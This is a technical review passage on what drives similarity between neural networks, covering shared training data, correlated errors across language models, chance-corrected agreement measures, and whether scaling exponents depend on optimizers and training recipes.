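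Ciernik and colleagues measured consistency, the correlation between model pairs' similarity scores on one dataset and their scores on another. If three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on another, the correlation is 1, although every score has changed. Across all their models and datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, but models trained on images and text were the most similar to one another.

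The range of each factor matters too, because a factor usually looks more important in a study that varies it more. Ciernik and colleagues included only models trained on large, varied datasets, which left less room for training data to have an effect. They note that training on less diverse data noticeably affected consistency. Conwell and colleagues' collection, much of which Mahner and colleagues reused, also included networks trained on narrower sets of images.

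Objective and data were also correlated in the sample. Only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had learned from labels. With so many combinations missing, Ciernik and colleagues could not fully separate the two factors, a problem they acknowledge.

The evidence for an effect of architecture has a similar weakness. The convolutional networks that Sirikova and Chan compared were mostly classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, while the transformers included several image–text models. The transformers formed one cluster despite their different objectives, which is some evidence that architecture matters. But the sample had no convolutional image–text model for comparison. Sirikova and Chan also did not correct for the differences in chance baselines that Gröger and colleagues describe. They assumed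 that CKA depends little on the choice of test images, whereas Ciernik and colleagues found that similarities on ImageNet transferred relatively poorly to CIFAR-10.

When some combinations of architecture and objective are missing or rare, a comparison can show an effect that does not exist. *MOSAIC* (2026), a study of models that analyze images of tissue, compares pairs that share an architecture or objective with pairs that do not. Suppose that similarity depends only on the objective, and is 0.8 for models that share one and 0.4 for models that do not. Suppose also that a collection contains four convolutional classifiers, one transformer classifier, one convolutional image–text model and four transformer image–text models. Pairs with the same architecture then have an average similarity of 0.64, and pairs with different architectures 0.53. Architecture appears to matter only because pairs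 with the same architecture are more likely to share an objective.

The 35 ImageNet models that Wu and colleagues compared come closer to a crossed design, because both the convolutional networks and the transformers included supervised and self-supervised versions. CKA separated these groups by about four standard deviations and also distinguished supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks. Architecture and objective therefore both affected representational similarity when the training data was held fixed, though this result does not show which had the larger effect.

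Training new networks gives more control, but only if the experiment includes the necessary combinations of factors. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of one vision transformer. They report that model size, amount of training and image type each affect similarity to the brain, and that these factors interact. But they varied image type at only one model size, 300 million weights, training one network each on everyday, satellite and cell images. Their experiment therefore could not show whether the effect of image type depends on model size.

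There may be no general ranking of architecture, data and objective by their effect on similarity. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models are more similar when their data or tasks overlap, and especially when both do. If the effects of data and task interact rather than simply adding up, the importance of the training data depends on the objective, and a single ranking would be misleading.

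### Small models and frontier models

A fully crossed design is feasible for small image classifiers but soon requires a lot of compute for language models. For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the 135 runs in the three-factor design above would take about 343,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as the entire original Pythia suite took.

For frontier models, researchers can observe only what companies release, and companies often keep training details secret. Outsiders who see only a model's answers cannot compare its representations with those of other models. They can run crossed experiments on small models of several sizes and check whether an effect grows or shrinks with size, but extrapolating from them to frontier models is a big step. They can also publish a prediction before the next model comes out. A failed prediction would count against the claim, but a correct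 one would not show which shared factor was responsible.

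## Shared training data as a rival explanation

When two language models give the same answer, they may have learned it from the same web page. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM and other models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Networks can also share data in less obvious ways, only some of which count against a universality claim.

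### Four kinds of shared data

| What the networks share | Example | A claim it undermines | A claim it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same documents | Two language models that both train on Wikipedia | Any network that learns English forms this feature | Networks trained on Wikipedia form it |
| Different samples from one source | Two networks trained on separate halves of a collection of celebrity photographs | Networks trained on any photographs of faces behave this way | Networks trained on that collection do |
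| Text or images made by other models | A language model trained on another model's answers | Separate training runs arrive at the behavior on their own | Most models now available show it |
| Structure in the world | An English and a Chinese model that both learn about the same cities | The architecture alone produces the behavior | Networks that learn about the same world represent it alike |

Like the ImageNet photographs, shared documents are a confounder only if the claim also covers networks trained on other data. In that case, the feature might come from Wikipedia's style or choice of topics. Training networks on separate halves of one collection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since both halves reflect the habits of the same photographers and collectors.

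Structure in the world is a rival explanation only for claims that shared behavior comes from the architecture or the learning rule. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that this structure causes networks to converge.

Training one network on another's output can weaken even a narrow claim, because the networks are no longer independent. Engineers call this distillation when they do it deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on images that an earlier diffusion model had generated. Given the same noise, the two models produced matching images 80 percent of the time. In the team's main experiment, separately trained models also matched at least 70 percent of the time, so researchers could not tell from the images alone that one model had learned from the other.

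### Pairs of networks with a known overlap

Li and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size and controlled the fraction α of examples that appeared in both. They used the same fraction within every class, so changing α did not change the mix of classes. If each set had 2,500 cat photographs and α were 0.4, 1,000 would be in both sets and each set would have 1,500 of its own. For text, they cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and divided the blocks at random.

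The team trained a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), image classifiers on three datasets, and small GPT-style language models on Shakespeare or simple stories. They used ten seeds for each image experiment and six for each text experiment. CKA rose steadily with overlap in nearly every setup, both on test data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar data. The exceptions were some autoencoder results, which the team attributes to the model's small capacity.

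This is good evidence that shared examples make networks more alike. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, so differences in width cannot explain the rise. But even with no overlap (α = 0), the two training sets came from the same dataset. If CKA were 0.70 with no overlap and 0.80 with full overlap, the shared examples would account for the 0.10 increase, and the other 0.70 could come from the common dataset, the architecture, the structure of the world or chance.

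In a second experiment, the images stayed the same and the task changed. The team made a dataset called ColorShapeDigit800K, in which every image has a shape, a digit and a color, and varied which of these each network had to name:

| Overlap between tasks | First network names | Second network names | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one of three versions) | Shape and digit | Shape and color | 80 and 80 |
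| Full | Shape, digit and color | Shape, digit and color | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with the overlap between tasks, so shared images are not the only cause of similarity. But the number of classes rose too, and a network that classifies three attributes must represent more of each image, which could by itself make two such networks more alike. Training two networks to classify only shape would help separate these explanations, because their tasks would overlap fully but have only eight classes.

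Li and colleagues also used a statistic called mutual information to estimate how well each kind of overlap predicts CKA. Its value was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both increased together. The first two figures come from different sets of data and models, so they do not establish that tasks matter more than examples. All the networks were small, and the team never paired two different architectures.

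### Language models that make the same mistakes

Outsiders cannot control the training data of large commercial models, so they often look for shared mistakes instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

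After the team accounted for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. The team estimates that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, even if they come from different companies.

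These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training data. Models from one company often share training text and engineering methods, and sometimes share weights. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Such close agreement suggests a common origin, but outsiders would need records of how the companies built the models to confirm it.

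The baseline of 33 percent is also too low if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose every model that misses a question picks the three wrong options with probabilities of 75, 15 and 10 percent, independently of other models. Two such models agree 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² of the time, or about 60 percent. A misconception common in training data could make an answer tempting, but so could careless wording in the question.

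### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Raw agreement on all questions is even harder to interpret, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement c_obs is the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. This is how often they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, the agreement expected by chance is

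c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers identical mistakes. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. With four options, correcting for accuracy can reverse a ranking:

| Average probability of the right answer, both models | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
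|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 81.3% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 60% | 33.3% | 0.40 |

The less accurate pair agrees less often than the other pair, but more often than its accuracy predicts. Cohen's kappa, the measure used for the PolyPythias models, does not adjust for accuracy in this way.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both benchmarks. Excluding pairs from the same developer limits the influence of direct copying, but one developer can still train on text generated by another's model, and most developers use the same parts of the web.

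### Difficult questions and faulty tests

CAPA assumes that an independent model has the same chance of being right on every question. Suppose every model gets half the questions right because they are easy, and has a 40 percent chance of getting each of the others right, with its mistakes spread evenly over three wrong options. Each model's accuracy is 70 percent, so the expected agreement under CAPA's assumption is 52 percent. The actual agreement is 100 percent on the easy half and 28 percent on the hard half, or 64 percent overall. CAPA is therefore 0.25, even though the models' mistakes on any given question are independent.

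Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a model from educational testing:

Pr(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly the item distinguishes able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They then measured the remaining correlations between the models' errors. Accounting for item difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

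This does not prove that the models are independent, because the team estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model learned the same false statement, they would all miss the question about it, and the analysis would treat that question as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees. When the team analyzed only the forests, the errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only after the team added other kinds of models, which showed that some questions were hard mainly for forests.

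They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the items can explain any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone cannot settle how much of the agreement is due to difficulty. In a more detailed analysis of the Hugging Face models, they found clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than the types of question, which is evidence of some real dependence. For Helm, they could not tell whether there was any. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain why similarity rises with accuracy, though it could still explain much of the overall level of similarity.

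Errors in the answer key could produce that rise. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 percent of four-option questions, and the models' real mistakes are independent and random. If two models each actually miss 3 percent of the questions, they would give the same answer on 93 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong, mostly because both chose the correct answer. If each actually misses 40 percent, they would agree on only 35 percent of such questions. Researchers should therefore have experts check the questions that many accurate models seem to miss.

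*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* examines the errors that 15 models share when they make rough numerical estimates. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but their errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed this trend. The researchers also flagged 29 of the 529 items as possible errors in the answer key, because the models agreed with one another but not with the key. The answers to four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 items reduced the models' typical shared error by only 5.3 percent, so a faulty key is not the main cause. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining shared error came from similar training text or from the questions themselves.

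The way researchers run a test can also create a pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that a single model's errors were linked across questions only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Rotating the options exposed this preference, because it stayed with the letters when the answers moved.

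Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each event was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but does not separate their effects.

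The correlation is weak evidence of any of these causes, because the same outcome enters both errors. Two forecasters who guess independently and at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have strongly correlated errors on events that happen half the time. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's errors and the guesses add 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A fairer baseline would be the correlation between each model's errors and those of human forecasters on the same questions.

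### Experiments that remove shared data

Stronger tests change the data to eliminate one kind of sharing. On Schupbach's account, each test is useful if it rules out an explanation that earlier results left open.

| Test | What the networks no longer share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents from one source | Individual documents | Done for image generators and small language models |
| Different languages | Documents and vocabulary | Done for models with up to about 1.5 billion weights |
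| Images and text | The kind of data | Done, with disputed results |
| Artificial data | Everything in the data except what researchers build in | Done with artificial languages and simple distributions |
| Full records of training data | Nothing, but the records show what each pair shares | Mostly missing for leading commercial models |

In an early test with separate training data, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 100,000. The models turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which they could not have done by memorizing different photographs. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* reproduced the main results, though its models diverged in fine detail. As a further check, *Biased Generalization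 in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared two models both on images that one of them trained on and on images new to both.

The evidence for text is less direct. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 language models to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. It aligned the models using 3,000 common words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white. Bilingual models differed from English-only models by more than English-only models with different seeds differed from one another. Using separate English documents instead of shared ones raised this extra difference from 0.16 to 0.18 when the models saw equal amounts of English, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.32 when they trained for equally long. The direction of the change also varied between languages.

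In this experiment, sharing individual documents had no consistent effect, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that their image classifiers went through small datasets 70 to 100 times, which gives each example more influence.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) gave the same sentences, in translation, to nine models that had each trained on a different language. The average CKA across the 36 pairs of models was 0.78, but only 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched. English made up at most 0.1 percent of the other languages' training text. Five larger models from separate research groups averaged 0.71, and 0.18 with mismatched sentences.

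Mismatching also removes superficial similarities, such as sentence length and shared names or numbers, so CKA alone does not show that the models share meanings. A second experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, is more convincing. They found a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's, then used it to replace the German model's activations for one country with the English model's activations for another. This raised the German model's probability for the second country's capital in 85 percent of cases. Random activations raised it about half the time, and the German model's own activations for the second country raised it 98 percent of the time. The lowest success rate among four other languages was 66 percent. The team chose the layer at which to begin the replacement partly by how well it worked, so these rates may be somewhat too high.

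Training on the same documents cannot explain the similarity between these models. But separate corpora can still contain translations of the same articles, which a check for English text would not find. Similarity was also lower between less closely related languages, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, so some of it seems to depend on the languages as well as on the world they describe.

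Comparing a vision model with a language model removes a common language as an explanation for their agreement, but Gröger and colleagues found that only the agreement about neighborhoods clearly survived calibration. Many vision models have also learned from text in the form of captions, so a vision model trained only on images is a better choice for this comparison. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data.

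Artificial data give researchers the most control. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses artificial languages that share the upper-level rules for generating sentences but differ in their lower-level rules. If a similarity disappears when the upper-level rules differ too, it must come from those rules and not from the architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models on samples from a known mixture of normal distributions, so they could calculate the ideal solution. They found that the models could approach it with enough samples. Such experiments show that common structure can produce agreement, but they don't show how much of the agreement between commercial models it explains.

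To test whether shared training data explains the errors that models share, researchers need to know what each model trained on. Useful records would list the documents, or at least digital fingerprints of them, and identify any text generated by other models. Researchers could then measure the overlap for each pair of models and test whether it predicts their shared errors better than whether the same company developed both. The Pythia models' training text is public, but Kim and colleagues could not consistently find even the size and architecture of the models on HELM, many of which are proprietary.

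## Shared optimizers and training recipes as a rival explanation

Two networks with different architectures and no training text in common can still share an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule and a way of normalizing activations. The training recipes for most large language models are similar in these respects. For example, Adam and its close relatives remain the standard optimizers.

Shared training recipes can lead to similar behavior across networks in two ways. A recipe can cause the behavior directly, as when networks showed neural collapse under Adam but not under AdamW. It can also affect which architectures engineers keep, because they often test a new architecture with the recipe that suits their existing one and drop it if it trains badly. The remaining architectures may then be alike because they all suit the same recipe.

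A regularity of networks themselves should persist when researchers switch to another recipe that also trains well, but a regularity of current practice may not. A regularity of current practice may be enough to forecast next year's models if engineers keep their methods, but a general theory of how networks learn has to rest on regularities of networks themselves.

### Three proposed laws

Scaling exponents are a good test case because researchers have measured them under several recipes and disagree about the results. As a network grows, its loss L usually follows

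L = L₀ + c N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights and L₀ is the irreducible loss. If the exponent α is 1/3, each doubling of N leaves 79 percent of the reducible loss. Lowering the coefficient c by 10 percent cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent at every size, while raising α gives an advantage that grows with size.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models belong to one universality class. In their view the exponents are fixed, and architecture and data change only the coefficients:

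L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Each term comes from a different mechanism.

The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Softmax gives an answer a probability near 1 only if its score is far above the others, so a network that should be nearly certain has to keep enlarging its weights. Let β be the size of the weights. Only inputs close to the boundary between two answers still cause much loss, and their share shrinks as 1/β, so the loss is about k/β for some constant k. Gradient descent enlarges β at a rate of k/β², so β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

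The width term comes from superposition. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere. The squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

The depth term assumes that the layers make similar small corrections with independent errors. Averaging ℓ such errors reduces their variance by a factor of ℓ. Liu and Gore report that the evidence favors averaging over the alternative, in which the layers approximate a smooth process in ever finer steps and the term falls as 1/ℓ³.

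A transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ weights. If width and depth grow in proportion, as they should at the optimal shape, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss due to both together falls as N^(−1/3). When every training step uses new text, the amount of data D can replace τ. With the best balance of size and data, the reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6.

These exponents don't depend on how often different features occur in the data. The more common view is that loss follows a power law because feature frequencies follow one, so different data should lead to different exponents.

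### How strong are the fits?

Liu and Gore tested their formula on three families of language models: Pythia, the models from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, and the Farseer models from a 2025 study of scaling. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients and L₀. A good fit shows that the predicted exponents are consistent with the data, but other exponents might fit just as well.

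For example, they fitted the compute exponent of 1/6 to seven Chinchilla points and obtained an R² of 0.9995, where 1 is a perfect fit. If the true curve were exactly the one they found, with an L₀ of 1.76, then fitting seven evenly spaced points on it over a similar range with an exponent of 0.15 would still give an R² of about 0.9997, by lowering L₀ to 1.67.

Fits with free exponents are more informative, and Liu and Gore include some in their appendices:

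| Family | Points left out | Predicted exponents | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The first one or two checkpoints of each model | Time 1/3 | Time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | The 10 with the least training data, out of 245 | Width 1, depth 1, data 1/3 | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | The 80 with the highest loss, out of 404 | Size 1/3, data 1/3 | Size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

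Most of these values are close to the predictions, which supports the theory. But Farseer's size exponent is below 1/3 by more than three times its quoted uncertainty, and Chinchilla's width exponent is below 1 by about twice its uncertainty. Liu and Gore call both exponents "broadly consistent" with the theory without setting a tolerance.

The excluded points are another weakness. Liu and Gore argue that undertrained models don't yet follow the law, which is plausible because the formula describes large, well-trained models. But they tried several cutoffs for Chinchilla and Farseer and chose the ones that gave the smallest average uncertainty in the fitted constants, which favors the part of the data where the formula works best. Choosing a cutoff on one model family and applying it unchanged to the next would be a harder test.

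The narrow range of models also limits the evidence on width and depth. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three constants to six models, which have between 16 and 36 layers. Over that range, a term proportional to 1/√ℓ could match their depth term to within about 0.013 of loss if L₀ and the coefficient were free to change. They acknowledge that Pythia is less conclusive about width and depth than about time. In Farseer, width and depth always grow in the same proportion, so nobody can separate their effects. Engineers tend to choose similar proportions, which removes the variation a test would need.

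Even the same experiments can give different exponents. The Chinchilla paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, while Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues obtained 0.37 in 2024 from reconstructed data. Liu and Gore point out that both are close to 1/3, but with 1,000 times as much data, the data term would fall to 14 percent of its original value with an exponent of 0.28 and to 8 percent with 0.37. The two estimates also differ by 0.09, much more than the uncertainty of 0.01 that Liu and Gore give for their own estimate, so the fitting method can matter more than the scatter in the data.

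Liu and Gore did not fit a rival formula. One theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, and Liu and Gore suggest that it describes early training while their own theory describes later training. Researchers could fit both formulas to the smaller models and compare how well they predict the largest ones. But even if Liu and Gore's formula clearly predicted better, that would not rule out the influence of the training recipe, because all three families consist of similar transformers trained by similar methods.

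### Can the optimizer change the exponent?

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer can change the exponent relating loss to network size, at least in a simple model. They used networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and trained only the output weights. On data whose variance is distributed roughly as in language, the exponent was 0.118 ± 0.066 for gradient descent and 0.314 ± 0.023 for natural gradient, which rescales each step so that the network learns all directions equally fast. Doubling the network's size would therefore reduce the loss by 8 percent with gradient descent and 20 percent with natural gradient. When the variance was spread more evenly, the exponents were much closer, at 0.30 and 0.35.

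Part of this gap comes from unfinished training. Ramani and Jain stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps but calculated the natural-gradient solution directly. At their learning rate, a direction with 1/10,000 of the largest variance would still have 74 percent of its initial error at that point. Given enough steps and data, both methods should approach the same solution. However, a stand-in for the newer optimizer Muon reached an exponent of 0.31 in 2,000 steps, so the result doesn't depend on the direct calculation.

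These networks show that an exponent can depend on the optimizer when the number of steps is limited, but they do not test Liu and Gore's mechanisms because they have no softmax and learn no new features. Evidence from language models suggests that Muon does not have a better exponent than AdamW. Ramani and Jain cite a finding that Muon's compute advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion weights, whereas a better exponent should have made it grow.

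### Different optimizers with the same optimum

In September 2026, Lee, Basil and colleagues, in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, showed how optimizers can follow different loss curves and still share an exponent. The team, which includes Liu and Gore, trained a single softmax layer to reproduce the answers of another fixed layer. They divided the loss into one part that depends on the size of the weights and another that depends on their direction:

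| Measurement | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Time exponent of the size part | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Time exponent of the direction part | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Best learning rate as data D grow | Nearly constant | Falls as D^(−0.25) |
| Exponent of the best loss as data grow | 0.341 | 0.341 |

A higher learning rate η enlarges the weights faster but adds noise to their direction. In the team's theory of an idealized Adam, with a fixed batch size, the two parts of the loss are proportional to

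size part: (ηD)^(−2/5)

direction part: η^(4/5) D^(−1/5)

The best learning rate η balances the two parts of the loss, so it falls as D^(−1/6). Then ηD grows as D^(5/6), and both parts fall as D^(−1/3). The formulas differ for stochastic gradient descent, but the balanced loss again falls as D^(−1/3).

Lee and colleagues tested seven optimizers, including Muon. The data exponent was within 2.5 percent of 1/3 for six of them. For the seventh, it reached 1/3 only when the team also tuned the batch size. Common learning-rate schedules changed the coefficient but kept the exponent within 0.03 of 1/3, provided the peak learning rate stayed within a limit.

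This result supports only part of Liu and Gore's account, which treats the law for training time as fundamental and the law for data as its consequence. In the single layer, only the data law holds for every optimizer, and no single exponent describes Adam's loss over a run. The Pythia models were also trained with Adam, yet their time exponents were close to 1/3. Either the single layer leaves out something important about real models, or the Pythia exponents have another cause.

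The model in the experiment has no hidden layers and is trained without weight decay. Each input fully determines the correct answer, whereas the next word in a text is uncertain. Lee and colleagues report that the best learning rate for large language models falls faster as training data increases than it does in their experiment. They describe the comparison with language models as mixed and call for larger tests.

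Ramani and Jain's result does not contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Ramani and Jain measured how loss falls with network size, using squared error and fixed rules for the learning rate. Lee and colleagues measured how the best loss falls as the amount of data grows, with the learning rate tuned for each amount.

### A recipe that hid an architectural advantage

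Other studies find exponents that depend on the architecture. D'Amico and colleagues trained image classifiers whose exponents varied with both architecture and dataset. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments on artificial hierarchical languages in which convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did. It also cites studies in which changes to a system altered the coefficients but not the exponents. Such comparisons can mislead if the training recipe suits one architecture better than another.

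Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They modified a transformer so that, at two points, it normalizes the activations and adds back the output of its early layers. The change adds no weights and almost no computation. They tuned the learning rate, the amount of data per weight and other settings separately for each architecture. The standard transformer then needed 1.12 times as much compute as the modified one to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰.

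When the team reused the standard transformer's recipe for the modified one, the loss of a small model rose by 0.0078 and the improvement in the exponent disappeared. A lab that tested the modification only with its existing recipe could have concluded that architecture has no effect on the exponent, or dropped a design that gets better with scale.

The change in the exponent is small. If the compute advantage grows as C^δ, a rise from 1.12 to 1.25 over a hundredfold increase in compute gives δ = 0.024, or an exponent about 2 percent larger. The advantage of a second modification, which deepens the network partway through training, rose from 1.30 to 1.55, which implies a change of about 4 percent. By comparison, Farseer's free size exponent of 0.30 is 10 percent below the value Liu and Gore predict. Exponents could therefore be universal to within 10 percent but not to within 1 percent.

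Chen and colleagues estimated L₀ from the standard transformer and used the same value for every architecture. A different L₀ for the modified networks would change those networks' exponents. The team's forecast for a growing network with eight times the compute of any in the fit was close, with the actual loss only 0.03 lower. But the growing network's estimated 1.8-fold advantage at that scale depends on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer.

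### Identical or separately tuned recipes?

The two kinds of comparison answer different questions:

| | Same recipe for both architectures | Recipe tuned for each architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What happens if an engineer changes only the architecture? | How do the architectures compare at their best? |
| Main danger | The recipe may suit one of them better | One may receive more or better tuning |
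| What agreement shows | They behave alike under that recipe | They behave alike when each is trained well |

An identical recipe can create a false difference in exponents even if it suits both systems at first. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, Adam's best learning rate falls with dataset size D as D^(−0.25), while that of stochastic gradient descent hardly changes. Suppose a researcher finds the best rate for each optimizer on a small dataset, then keeps both rates while increasing the data 10,000-fold. The rate for gradient descent is still near its best value, but Adam's is now about ten times too high. Adam's loss would fall more slowly than it would at the best rate, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that Adam has a worse exponent.

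Separate tuning avoids this error but changes the recipe along with the architecture, so researchers can attribute any difference only to the two together. To make the comparison fair, they should give each architecture the same tuning budget and report the range of settings they tried. If they claim that a result holds for any reasonable recipe, they should also test several recipes that train each architecture well, since the best recipes for two architectures may still share many features.

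### A faster fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

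An acceleration like this might seem to refute fixed exponents, but it does not. If the reducible loss equals c C^(−1/6), it can fall faster because compute C grows faster or because better methods and data lower the coefficient c. How much either would have to change depends on the size of the reducible loss, which is not known:

| Reducible loss at the start of a year | Compute growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Compute growth needed for a fall of 0.156 | Reduction in c that would produce a fall of 0.156 without more compute |
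|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.6-fold | 82-fold | 52% |
| 0.60 | 1.3-fold | 6-fold | 26% |

The acceleration is evidence against the simpler explanation that compute grows at a steady rate while c and the exponent stay fixed, because the loss would then fall by less each year.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require a new exponent. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research, and used the compute it had not yet exploited to train larger models. The research would have lowered the coefficient, and the larger training runs would have increased C. gw presents this as the default hypothesis to beat, not as established fact.

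Better data could also have lowered the coefficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. Patel and Han measured question-answering scores instead of loss, so these figures don't apply directly to OpenAI's models.

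On the other hand, some inventions help more as compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If the advantage grew steadily between those points, the exponent would be about 13 percent larger. A company that adopted such a design while scaling up would also see its loss fall faster.

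The measurements are uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the acceleration would look larger.

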